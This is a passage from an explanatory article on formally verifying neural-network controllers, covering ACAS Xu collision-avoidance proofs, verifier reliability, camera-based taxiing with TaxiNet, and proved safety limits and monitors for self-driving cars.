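| Average collisions per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest own aircraft in any simulated collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
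| Fastest own aircraft in a collision found by backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

In the second situation, a developer who ran 1.5 million simulations would have had a 93% chance of seeing no collisions. The simulations of the level case did reveal a problem, but nearly all their collisions involved a very slow aircraft and a very fast intruder.

The original developers' simulations instead estimated how much the system reduces the overall risk of collision, using realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise. A system can reduce that risk and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened. For a regulator comparing ACAS Xu with having no system, the overall reduction may well be more important.

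All these results concern an early research prototype, not the standard that ACAS Xu equipment in service has to meet. They are not evidence that fielded equipment has the same faults, or that it has the properties proved for the prototype.

### Safety without a time limit

For the vertical system, an open-loop check can establish closed-loop safety. Teuber and colleagues started from the envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had proved safe, and checked whether the networks choose a permitted advisory in every situation covered by the envelope's invariant. This property concerns single outputs, like those that Reluplex proved. But because it comes from a proof about flight, a network that has it is safe for an encounter of any length, without any rounding of its inputs.

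Checking it is hard because the envelope's conditions contain squares, like (w − v)² in the example above, and the available network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues enclosed the curves between straight lines, searched for violations with a verifier called nnenum, and used an exact method to discard any violations caused only by this approximation. The conditions also combine in so many ways that writing out every combination could have produced up to 39 trillion queries for the verifier. A better way of grouping them reduced this to 19,000.

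Teuber and colleagues examined prototype networks with 270 neurons, for intruders in level flight and with 6 to 40 seconds left. There is one network for each previous advisory. After "do not climb" and "do not descend", the next advice is always safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. After the other six advisories, to climb or descend at a certain rate, the next advice is sometimes unsafe. The researchers mapped every region of inputs with a violation and found between 5,259 and 49,428 per network. In one example, after an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the network advises a descent at the same rate, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later.

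Even the two positive results are narrow, because they leave out the advisory "clear of conflict", and Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples for those two networks as well when intruders were climbing or descending. Still, their method gives developers a complete list of where a network goes wrong, which they could use to retrain it or to decide when a fallback should take over.

The group found the same gap between average and worst-case performance in a network of their own, which they had trained to steer an airship in gusty wind. It performed very well on average, but they proved it unsafe in large parts of its input space, where unlikely gusts could make it fail.

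### When the verifier makes the mistake

These proofs depend on the software that produces them. Most verifiers are designed to reason about exact real numbers but calculate in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, because rounding loses the 1, but gives 1 if it subtracts first. A verifier can therefore "prove" a property that narrowly fails. Rounding also affects the network when it runs, so two computers that add in a different order may give different advice for a borderline input.

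Reluplex was also vulnerable to rounding errors. It used floating-point numbers because exact arithmetic would have made it at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps and recalculated if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this increases confidence in the result but doesn't guarantee that it's correct.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a report on an annual contest between verifiers, lists incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools. One newcomer had 955 such cases, largely because of a last-minute bug in the way it wrote down counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one, in a test where the designers had deliberately hidden counterexamples. The 2026 version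 of nnenum had 58, one of them on an ACAS Xu network. The 2024 proofs used an earlier version, so this doesn't refute them, but it is a reason to confirm them with a second tool.

The organisers have trouble deciding what counts as a mistake. In earlier competitions, they accepted counterexamples that violated the conditions by a tiny margin, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be right. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it exactly satisfies the conditions when the organisers run the network on a fixed software version.

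False proofs are harder to expose than false counterexamples, which can be checked by running the network on them. On two small image-recognition networks, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. ACT may be better at this task, but the test was unlikely to reveal false proofs because its designers had removed most cases with counterexamples in advance, and ACT had ten incorrect results elsewhere. As a long-term goal, Ladner and colleagues propose requiring every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

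### How large a network can be

Verification has become much faster. Reluplex needed an average of 2.7 hours for each of its 41 proofs of the first property. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of an ACAS Xu network and one of the ten properties, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved 139 and refuted 47. One of the three, Vibecheck, came second overall with no incorrect results. Its makers created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

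The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network has. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) also lists it among the previous year's benchmarks. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for VGG-16, but these were properties of local robustness, meaning that small changes to some or all of the pixels in a single picture cannot change its classification. The ACAS Xu properties cover wide ranges of speeds, distances and angles. Teuber and colleagues note that verifiers of local robustness examine only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and they consider the 270 neurons in their own study close to the limit for proofs about all possible inputs.

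The type of network also matters. The two networks on which α,β-CROWN settled only 123 of 200 cases are small, with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. But they are transformers, the architecture also used in language models, and contain more complicated functions than ReLU. For a set of traffic-sign classifiers, no tool proved any property, although the tools found counterexamples in 36 of the 45 cases.

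Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the networks lose accuracy. One such classifier, which sorts small pictures into ten categories, gets 57% of them right. It is provably right for only 35% if every pixel may change by up to 3% of its range. Verifying a network that interprets images from an aircraft's camera is also difficult because nobody can specify which images should count as a runway.

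One of the competition's closed-loop problems is to verify a small drone's controller with a Lyapunov function, the energy-like quantity used in the stability proofs for adaptive control. The designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with another small network, so that the controller, function and physics form a single network that ordinary tools can handle. The two best tools proved 68 of the 80 cases and refuted the other 12. The 68 proofs assume that the drone moves as the physics network predicts, but that network learned only an approximation of the physics.

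## Steering an aircraft by camera: verifying around a network that has no specification

Engineers can specify when ACAS Xu's networks should advise a turn because the inputs are a handful of numbers, but they can't write such a specification for a network that receives photographs. TaxiNet, an experimental network from Boeing, takes an image from a camera on a taxiing aircraft and estimates how far the aircraft is from the taxiway's centreline and at what angle it is pointing. A conventional controller uses these two estimates to steer, which pilots do by eye. TaxiNet has 24 layers, and its weights are frozen.

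The decision delegated to TaxiNet is narrow, because separate planning software chooses the waypoints and the network only helps the aircraft travel between them. *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (2026) points out that the network cannot determine where the aircraft is at the airport. An aircraft could therefore follow the centreline perfectly along the wrong taxiway.

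### Why nobody can write the requirement in pixels

The estimated distance should be close to the true distance, but the true distance depends on where the aircraft is, and the network receives only an image. To turn this requirement into a condition on pixels, someone would have to describe every image the camera could take from, say, two metres left of the line, in any light, on wet or dry concrete, with fresh or worn paint. Researchers often use a simplified TaxiNet that reads greyscale images of only 8 by 16 pixels. Even at that size, with 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible images has 309 digits, and nearly all of those images show nothing recognisable.

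*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about cars. Defining lane markings by the colour of pixels is unrealistic, but it is easy to say that a lane detector should report the car's distance from the middle of the lane. Engineers can test that requirement on images taken from known positions, but a network verifier can't prove it, because the requirement relates the network's output to the car's actual position, which is outside the network.

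Verifiers can prove local robustness to small pixel changes, as they did for VGG-16. These proofs are useful because even slight changes to an input can make a network react incorrectly, as Tran and Xiang point out in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (2020). But a network that reports "on the centreline" for every image is perfectly robust, and it would let the aircraft roll onto the grass. A passing cloud also changes every pixel by more than such proofs usually allow. Safety depends on how mistakes follow one another as the aircraft moves, since a single wrong estimate may do no harm if the next one is right.

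### From a table of mistakes to a probability

Engineers can work around the missing specification by counting how often the network is wrong and putting those frequencies into a model of how the aircraft moves. Suppose an aircraft is either centred or off-centre, and engineers have tested the network on 1,000 images of each.

| True position | Reported as centred | Reported as off-centre |
|---|---|---|
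| Centred | 950 | 50 |
| Off-centre | 100 | 900 |

Such a table is called a confusion matrix. Suppose also that the controller does nothing when the report is "centred" and steers when it is "off-centre". Steering moves a centred aircraft off-centre. An off-centre aircraft returns to the centre if it steers and leaves the taxiway if it does nothing. At each step, the aircraft therefore moves from centred to off-centre with probability 0.05, and from off-centre to off the taxiway with probability 0.1.

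| Step | Centred | Off-centre | Left the taxiway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 94.75% | 4.75% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 94.3% | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 4.7% | 1.4% |

After 30 steps, the aircraft has a 13% chance of having left the taxiway, even though the network is right at least 90% of the time in either position. This model is a Markov chain because the next state depends only on the current one. A probabilistic model checker does the same arithmetic for larger chains, and its answer is exact for the model, unlike an average over simulated runs.

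The example also makes the questionable assumption that consecutive mistakes are independent. Leaving the taxiway takes two mistakes in a row, so the model gives a risk of 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5% for the first two steps. If the same glare spoils both images, the second mistake may be almost certain after the first, which would bring the risk close to 5%.

### TaxiNet's 11,108 images

Păsăreanu and colleagues applied this method to TaxiNet in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). They divided the distance from the centreline into five bands, each 3.2 metres wide, and the heading into three. An aircraft more than 8 metres from the line had left the taxiway. They then ran the network on 11,108 images with known positions. These are the results for heading.

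| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

The network identified the heading correctly in 70% of the images and did much worse when the aircraft pointed to the right, perhaps because of where the camera was mounted. The group built a similar table for distance and combined both tables with a model of the controller and the aircraft's motion. The model checker PRISM then computed the chance that an aircraft starting on the line and pointing straight ahead would leave the taxiway.

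The study presents these probabilities only as graphs, but it publishes its model's code. Calculated by hand from that code, the chance of leaving the taxiway is about 0.9% within 4 steps and roughly 21% within 30. The group considers a short horizon sufficient because the controller only steers between neighbouring waypoints. Its industrial partner cared more about trends than exact values because the system was at an early stage.

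The uncertainty in the counts carries over to all these numbers. In the two-state example, 100 mistakes in 1,000 images are compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 12%, which alone puts the four-step risk between 1.2% and 1.7%. For TaxiNet, the group used FACT, a tool that turns the counts into a confidence interval for the final probability. At confidence levels from 95% to 99%, the intervals for leaving the taxiway within four steps lay between 0 and about 4%. FACT could not handle more than four steps within two hours.

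The intervals also leave out any confusion that never occurred in the data. TaxiNet never classified a left heading as a right one in 2,101 images, so the model assigns this error zero probability. The true rate could still be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence, by the formula that Kalra and Paddock apply to cars.

In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) identify another gap, which is that each band gets a single error rate even though the network's performance varies within the band. If most test images of the middle band came from close to the line, the measured error rate will be too low for an aircraft 1.5 metres from it. Their method estimates how performance changes within each band and replaces every probability with an interval. They prove that, with high probability, the resulting model does not overstate the real system's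 safety. They tested the method on emergency braking in a driving simulator, using the object detector YOLO11.

The TaxiNet result is a proof about a model whose most important numbers come from samples. *Closed-loop Analysis* says the result holds only if the images are independent draws from the situations the aircraft will meet and those situations do not change. It also calls the result an average-case analysis. This is weaker than the ACAS Xu proofs, which covered every input in a range, but the method works for a network of any size because it doesn't require looking inside the network.

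### Rejecting doubtful images

The group then added a runtime monitor, which does look inside the network. They used TaxiNet's behaviour on known images to extract rules that predict errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One rule sets limits on the activity of seven neurons. If an image triggers a rule, the system discards it and takes another. After a fixed number of rejections in a row, it hands control to a fallback such as the pilot.

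Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% passed, and the network was more accurate on these. The recalculated chance of leaving the taxiway fell from about 0.9% to 0.4% over 4 steps and from roughly 21% to 14% over 30 steps. The confidence intervals also narrowed.

The study found that pilots would very rarely have to take over. But the model assumes that each new image has an 82.1% chance of passing whether or not the previous one passed, which makes the probability of five rejections in a row about 0.02%. A low sun that spoils one image will probably spoil the next four as well, so pilots might have to take over much more often than the model predicts.

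### Deriving the accuracy that safety requires

Engineers can also start from the safety requirement and work out what the network has to get right, instead of measuring the network and computing the risk. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) do this for TaxiNet in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. They first check that the aircraft stays on the taxiway if every estimate is correct, which exposes errors in the controller. Then they let the estimates take any value and search backwards from the states where the aircraft has left the taxiway. This yields the weakest assumption, which describes every sequence of estimates that keeps the aircraft safe.

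In the two-state example, the weakest assumption is that the network never outputs "centred" when the aircraft is off-centre. The assumption places no limit on the opposite error. Developers can use it to decide which errors to train away and which to test for.

A monitor can't check this assumption because it has no access to the true position. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore derive a stricter version that uses only the network's estimates. In the example, an aircraft that starts centred is off-centre after one report of "off-centre", so the next report must also be "off-centre". If it is "centred", the monitor has to intervene. This guarantee requires no statistics about the network, but it holds only if the starting position and the model of the aircraft's motion are right. A gust of wind that the model omits would make the monitor's inferred position wrong. The guarantee also requires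 a safe way to intervene. A monitor that stops the aircraft too often is useless, so the group used the network's error rates to calculate how often it would be triggered.

Perception contracts are a related approach. A contract specifies which estimates are acceptable for each true state. It might allow an error of several metres near the middle of the taxiway, but almost none in the dangerous direction at the edge. Engineers first prove that the aircraft is safe whenever the estimates satisfy the contract. This proof uses well-established methods, because the contract replaces the camera and the network. Engineers then test on labelled images whether the network satisfies the contract, but this does not prove that it always will.

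If the network breaks the contract in some conditions, engineers can exclude them from the operating conditions and try again. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) did this for an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through a series of gates, and identified a low sun as a possible danger. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses contracts during operation. The system works out every true state that the contract allows given the current estimate, and acts as if it were in the riskiest one. This method also relies on a contract that engineers have checked only against data.

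### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Another line of work keeps the network in the proof and replaces the camera with a second network that generates an image for any position. The combined network takes only a few numbers as input, so the tools for verifying networks like ACAS Xu's apply to it. Sydney Katz and colleagues did this for the simplified TaxiNet in 2022. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett built a better generator, whose extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting (*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, 2026). A version with 50,000 parameters reproduced unseen taxiway images more faithfully than the earlier generator, which had 2.76 million.

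The verification procedure was run on a car that has to brake before an obstacle, with the car's possible starting distances and speeds divided into 10,000 cells.

| Camera replaced by | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generator, grey images, previous method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Earlier generator, grey images, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| New generator, colour images, new method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

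Most of the unsafe cells would be unsafe with any controller. Full braking slows the simulated car by about 7.9 metres per second every second, which is too little to stop it in time from nearly a third of the starting conditions.

In these experiments, the more accurate network was harder to verify. Within ten hours on one graphics processor, the procedure proved 120 cells safe when a small convolutional network estimated the distance, but only 10 when a larger network did so using attention, the mechanism behind language models. The larger network's average error was less than half the smaller one's.

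The proofs cover every image that the generator can produce in the stated conditions, which is more than a confusion matrix covers. But Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee that the generator's images match the camera's. They also trained and tested the generator on simulated images, so there is a further gap between the simulation and a real road.

### When the light changes

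Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, showed how much the choice of images matters. When they split TaxiNet's test images by brightness, the network got the heading right in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They then computed the worst-case chance of straying too far from the line over 40 steps, for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight.

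| First 20 steps | Last 20 steps | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Mixed | Mixed | 30.7% |

The mixed row uses a single table for all images, as the 2023 study did. Its figure of 30.7% is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one.

Watson and colleagues also deal with light that changes in an unknown order. They look for a condition, similar to an invariant, on the aircraft's likely positions that every 20-step stretch preserves, whether bright or dark. If each stretch that starts within this condition fails with probability at most ε, then k stretches in any order fail with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. For ε = 1% and ten stretches, this bound is 9.6%. The method needs a complete list of visual conditions and enough images of each, so the bound does not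 cover fog if fog is missing from the list.

Conformal prediction attaches a margin of error to each estimate without assuming anything about the network. Engineers run the network on, for example, 99 calibration images with known positions, sort the errors by size and take the 95th smallest, say 1.2 metres. If the next image comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The true position therefore has at least a 95% chance of being within 1.2 metres of the estimate.

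This guarantee is rigorous, but it is an average over the kinds of images in the calibration set. If most of those images are bright, the margin can hold for 95% of images overall and still usually fail in the dark. The guarantee also applies to only one image at a time. To keep the total risk over 30 steps within 5% without assuming that errors are independent, engineers can allow each step a risk of 1 in 600, which requires at least 599 calibration images and usually a much wider margin. Mitra and colleagues describe a study that used conformal prediction to guarantee, with 75% probability, the safety of a simulated racing car with noisy laser sensors.

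Out-of-distribution detectors are meant to flag images that differ from the network's training images, so that the system can slow down or call for help. They would address the assumption that conformal prediction leaves open, and Mitra and colleagues suggest combining them with probabilistic models like TaxiNet's. But a detector is useful only if it registers the dangerous images as unusual. Cleaveland and colleagues note that detectors do not guarantee correct predictions on the images they let through. The detectors' error rates are also estimated from samples, and nobody can sample every kind of unfamiliar image.

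In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) calculate how likely the model is to fit a new environment. They give each error rate an interval, for instance 8% to 12%, and compute the chance of failure for the worst values in the intervals. Then they collect labelled data in the new environment and calculate the probability that its error rates fall within the intervals. The result combines the two probabilities, as in "with 97% confidence, the system is safe with a probability of at least 99%". If the new error rate is really 30%, the confidence drops towards zero, so engineers can tell that they should not rely on the old proof. The researchers tested the method on a synthetic example and on a simulated car that has to gain momentum to climb a hill.

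This reply is the most transparent because it assigns a probability to the assumption that the others simply make. It requires engineers to collect a new set of images with known positions in every new environment before anyone relies on the system there. The probability also depends on the engineers' prior beliefs about the error rates, though less so as data accumulate.

The network also changes. After seeing TaxiNet's confusion matrices, the industrial partner began retraining it, which should make it safer but also makes the matrices outdated. Mitra and colleagues list the transfer of proofs from one version of a network to the next as an open question.

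## Self-driving cars: a learning driver inside a proved safety limit

A driverless car's software decides when to pull out, how closely to follow and whether to overtake, and its developers keep retraining it. Nobody can write a complete specification of good driving, and a proof about one version of the software would not cover the next. Engineers can leave the driving software unverified if they add a much smaller program that can overrule it, and prove that the smaller program keeps the car safe.

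Lui Sha described this design, known as Simplex, in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), whose thesis Sha supervised, describes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) applies it to cars. An advanced controller drives, a baseline controller stands by with a simple emergency response, and a decision module switches to the baseline controller while that response can still prevent a crash. The safety proof covers only the baseline controller and the decision module, so it still holds if the advanced controller contains errors or keeps learning.

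### How much road a car needs

The switch has to happen before it is too late to brake. Take a car heading straight for a stationary obstacle at speed v, with brakes that slow it at the rate b. It needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and 5 metres per second squared, that is 40 metres. If d is the distance to the obstacle, the condition to preserve is

d ≥ v²/2b

Full braking preserves the inequality d ≥ v²/2b. The distance d shrinks at the rate v, and v²/2b also shrinks at the rate v because the speed falls at the rate b. The difference between the two sides therefore stays the same until the car stops. Since v²/2b is never negative, d can't fall below zero, so the car never hits the obstacle.

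The advanced controller needs some extra room because the software makes decisions only at intervals. Suppose it decides every 0.1 seconds (ε) and the car can accelerate by at most 2 metres per second squared (A). In one interval, the car covers up to 2.01 metres and reaches 20.2 metres per second, from which it needs 40.8 metres to stop. The advanced controller may therefore do what it likes for the next interval if

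d ≥ vε + Aε²/2 + (v + Aε)²/2b

which comes to 42.8 metres. If the distance is any shorter, the car must brake. Either way the first condition still holds at the end of the interval, so it is an invariant, and the car is safe for any number of intervals whatever the advanced controller tries to do.

On a wet road the same car might brake at only 3 metres per second squared. Braking alone would then take 66.7 metres. A car that accelerates for one last interval when it is 42.8 metres from the obstacle, then brakes as hard as it can, would hit the obstacle at almost 13 metres per second. The proof is still correct, but its assumption about braking doesn't hold on this road.

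### Turning the proof into a monitor

An engineer who programs the 42.8-metre check by hand could make a mistake. The theorem prover KeYmaera X avoids this with an algorithm called ModelPlex. ModelPlex starts from a theorem in differential dynamic logic, the logic used in the proofs about aircraft advisories, and derives arithmetic conditions that a computer can check as the car drives. It also proves that these conditions are correct.

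ModelPlex produces two runtime monitors. The controller monitor checks whether the proof permits the controller's chosen action. The model monitor checks whether the car then moves as the equations predict. For example, if a car travelling at speed v accelerates at rate A for t seconds, its speed should rise by At and it should cover a distance of vt + At²/2. The monitors may raise false alarms, but while both checks pass, the safety theorem applies to the real car.

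The model monitor would detect the wet road only once the car had begun to brake. In the first 0.1 seconds of braking, the speed would fall by 0.3 metres per second instead of 0.5, and the monitor would immediately and correctly report that the guarantee had lapsed. By then the car would need about 66 metres to stop and have only about 39, so the alarm would come too late.

### Learning inside the limit

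The proof permits many actions but doesn't determine which is best. A car that always dropped further back would be safe but would never reach its destination. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer leave the choice to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually learns to choose those that earn a higher reward. As long as the model monitor detects no departure from the model, the learner may choose only among actions that the controller monitor accepts. Fulton and Platzer prove that if the model is accurate, the car stays safe during and after learning. This holds for any learning algorithm, because every permitted action preserves the invariant.

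The experiment tested the method in a simulation of one car following another. The learner could brake, accelerate or hold its relative speed. The trained driver was then run from each of 12,848 starting situations in which a crash was avoidable. A repeat of the experiment used a wrong physical model, in which the gap between the cars suddenly shrank by 2 units with a probability of 5%. These are the results after 100,000 training steps.

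| | Crashes | Loses the car ahead | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, with monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Accurate model, without monitors | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Wrong model, with monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Wrong model, without monitors | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented every crash when the model was accurate, as the theorem predicts. But the monitored driver lost the car ahead from 96% of the starting situations, so it was safe but not very useful. The unmonitored driver was so bad that we can learn little from the comparison about how much a competent driver would gain from monitors. Fulton and Platzer used a simple learning method that stores a value for each combination of situation and action, and they call their experiments preliminary.

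With the wrong model, the theorem no longer applied, yet crashes remained rare. They became more common as errors did. In a further experiment, there were 3 crashes at an error probability of 5%, 18 at 25% and 41 at 50%. When the model monitor detects a mismatch, the algorithm lifts all restrictions because they came from a model that has turned out to be wrong. This is logical, but it gives complete freedom to a learner that has not been proved safe when conditions are least familiar. A version that rewarded the learner for returning to behaviour that fitted the model had 2, 16 and 34 crashes at the same probabilities.

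*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) gives the car several candidate models instead of one. The learner may take only actions that are safe according to all of them, and the algorithm discards a model when observations contradict it. The learner can also choose actions to help tell the models apart. In the braking example, the candidates could be a dry road and a wet one. The car would at first keep the 70 metres that the wet road requires. If a light test of the brakes ruled out the wet road, 42.8 metres would be enough.

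In a simulation of 1,000 trips with an unknown error in the car's acceleration, this method caused no crashes, while the earlier one caused 204. Fulton and Platzer prove that the method is safe if one of the candidate models is accurate. But the error in their simulation stayed constant throughout each trip, whereas conditions on real roads change. A car that has discarded its wet-road model on a dry stretch has no protection when it reaches a shaded bend that is still wet. They built another version for cars that move between tasks, such as from a junction to a crosswalk, which restores all the candidate models at each change of task.

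### Shields computed by search

A shield does the same job as a controller monitor, but a computer can build it by searching a finite model, so nobody has to find an invariant. Suppose a car moves along a row of cells towards a wall. In each step it can change its speed by at most one, and it then moves as many cells as its new speed. At speed 2 with no free cells left, even slowing to speed 1 ends in the wall, so the search marks this state as lost. At speed 3 with two free cells, the best option is to slow to speed 2, but that uses up both cells and leads to the lost state, so the search marks this state as well. The search continues until there are no more states to mark.

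The shield then blocks every action that leads to a marked state. At speed 2 with four free cells, it stops the learner from accelerating, because that would leave the car at speed 3 with only one free cell. The learner can still choose between keeping its speed and slowing down, and it can keep revising that choice while it is in use.

Fulton and Platzer describe a method by Alshiekh and colleagues that derives shields from a temporal-logic specification and a simplified model of the surroundings. Jansen and colleagues extended the method to relax a shield when it is too strict for the learner to reach its goal. A shield depends on its model just as the braking proof does. If the real car sometimes skids one cell further than the model allows, some states that the search left unmarked are in fact lost.

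### Checking each manoeuvre before driving it

At a junction the car also has to consider where everyone else might go. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, estimate that there are at least 10⁸² distinct traffic situations, counting ten other road users, five lanes and 20 possible values for each measurement. Since nobody can verify them all in advance, their software verifies each manoeuvre just before the car carries it out. It repeats four steps:

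1. Compute every place that each road user could reach in the next few seconds without breaking traffic law.
2. Take the path that the car's ordinary planner proposes, and find the last point on it from which the car could still escape a collision.
3. Plan an emergency manoeuvre from that point, by braking or swerving, to a state in which the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still where stopping is allowed.
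4. Check that the path and the emergency manoeuvre avoid every place computed in the first step. If they do, the car may start on the path. If they don't, it carries out the emergency manoeuvre it verified in the previous round.

The car therefore always has a verified way out, and the guarantee rests on this invariant. The planner can be a neural network or any other program, because the proof doesn't depend on how it chooses a path. The first step is fast enough because it uses simplified models of cars and pedestrians. These models can move more freely than the real ones, so the computed area covers everything the real ones could do. If a road user breaks a rule, for instance by reversing in a lane, the software no longer relies on them to obey that rule.

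Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* reports 127 experiments with a BMW 7-series. In one group, they put a foam car in the lane and replaced the planner with a malicious one that picked random speeds and swerved from side to side. The BMW stopped just in front of the foam car. In other experiments, it swerved onto the shoulder to avoid a car that cut in and braked, and changed lanes to avoid a pedestrian. The BMW had no collisions, but the car that cut in existed only in the software, and the pedestrian was a foam figure with simulated movements.

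They also recorded four human-driven trips through afternoon traffic near Munich and computed afterwards how often the software would have intervened. In the trip with the most interventions, it ran 6,157 checks and would have intervened in 101, or 1.64%. Pek and Althoff examined these 101 cases one by one.

| Reason for intervening | Checks |
|---|---|
| Driver too close to the car ahead | 26 |
| Very uncertain sensor information | 18 |
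| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 |
| Software lacked right-of-way rules | 33 |
| Failure to compute an existing emergency manoeuvre | 14 |
| Another car driving off the edge of the map | 7 |

They consider the first 47 interventions justified and the other 54 unnecessary. The longest unnecessary one would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%. A human was driving, so these figures measure how often the software would interrupt ordinary driving, not how many crashes it would prevent.

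In a further study in 2020, the software looked three to six seconds ahead in simulations built from test drives in the city, according to *The accident preventers* (2020), a statement from the Technical University of Munich. Althoff said it prevented accidents without making the car drive any worse.

### Never the cause of an accident

The Munich software doesn't promise that the car will never be in a collision. No software could, since a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbour steers into it. The promise is that the car will not be to blame. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, made the same promise for the driving-technology company Mobileye. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. It has five rules:

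- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

The first rule becomes a minimum distance between a rear car at speed v_r and a front car at speed v_f:

d = v_r·ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

Here ρ is the rear car's response time, a its strongest acceleration during that time, b the braking it can guarantee, and B the hardest braking expected from the front car. If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. For a stationary obstacle the last term disappears, and the values used above again give 42.8 metres. If the front car is also travelling at 20 metres per second and brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared, it needs at least 25 metres to stop, so a gap of 17.8 metres is enough. Multiplying out the expression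 gives the formula that Loos, Platzer and Nistor had proved in 2011 and that the cruise-control agent relied on.

When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must brake after its response time until the gap is long enough again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never runs into the one ahead, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X to confirm that no collisions occur and derives monitors from the proof.

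Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the original formula compares only where the two cars come to rest, so it misses collisions that happen before then. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second, which can brake at 9 metres per second squared, is behind a car travelling at 20 metres per second, which brakes at only 3 metres per second squared. If the rear car takes half a second to respond and doesn't accelerate in that time, the formula gives a minimum distance of zero, because the rear car would come to rest behind the front one. But the rear car needs about 16 metres to avoid hitting the front car while both are still moving. The proof by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assumes that the front car brakes harder than the rear one, but their theorem doesn't state this condition. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for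 the missing cases.

Pek and Althoff object that RSS assumes other people follow common-sense rules, which they may not do. Their own method also assumes at first that other road users obey the law, but it drops this assumption for anyone who breaks a rule. Both methods also need correct information about where everyone is. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent sensing systems to detect every object. If each system makes a dangerous mistake once in about 30,000 hours, both will make one in the same hour about once in a billion hours, provided that nothing affects both at once, as heavy rain might.

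### Tempe and San Francisco

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 110 metres away from her, travelling at 44 miles per hour, which is close to the 20 metres per second of the braking example. It could have stopped in 40 metres.

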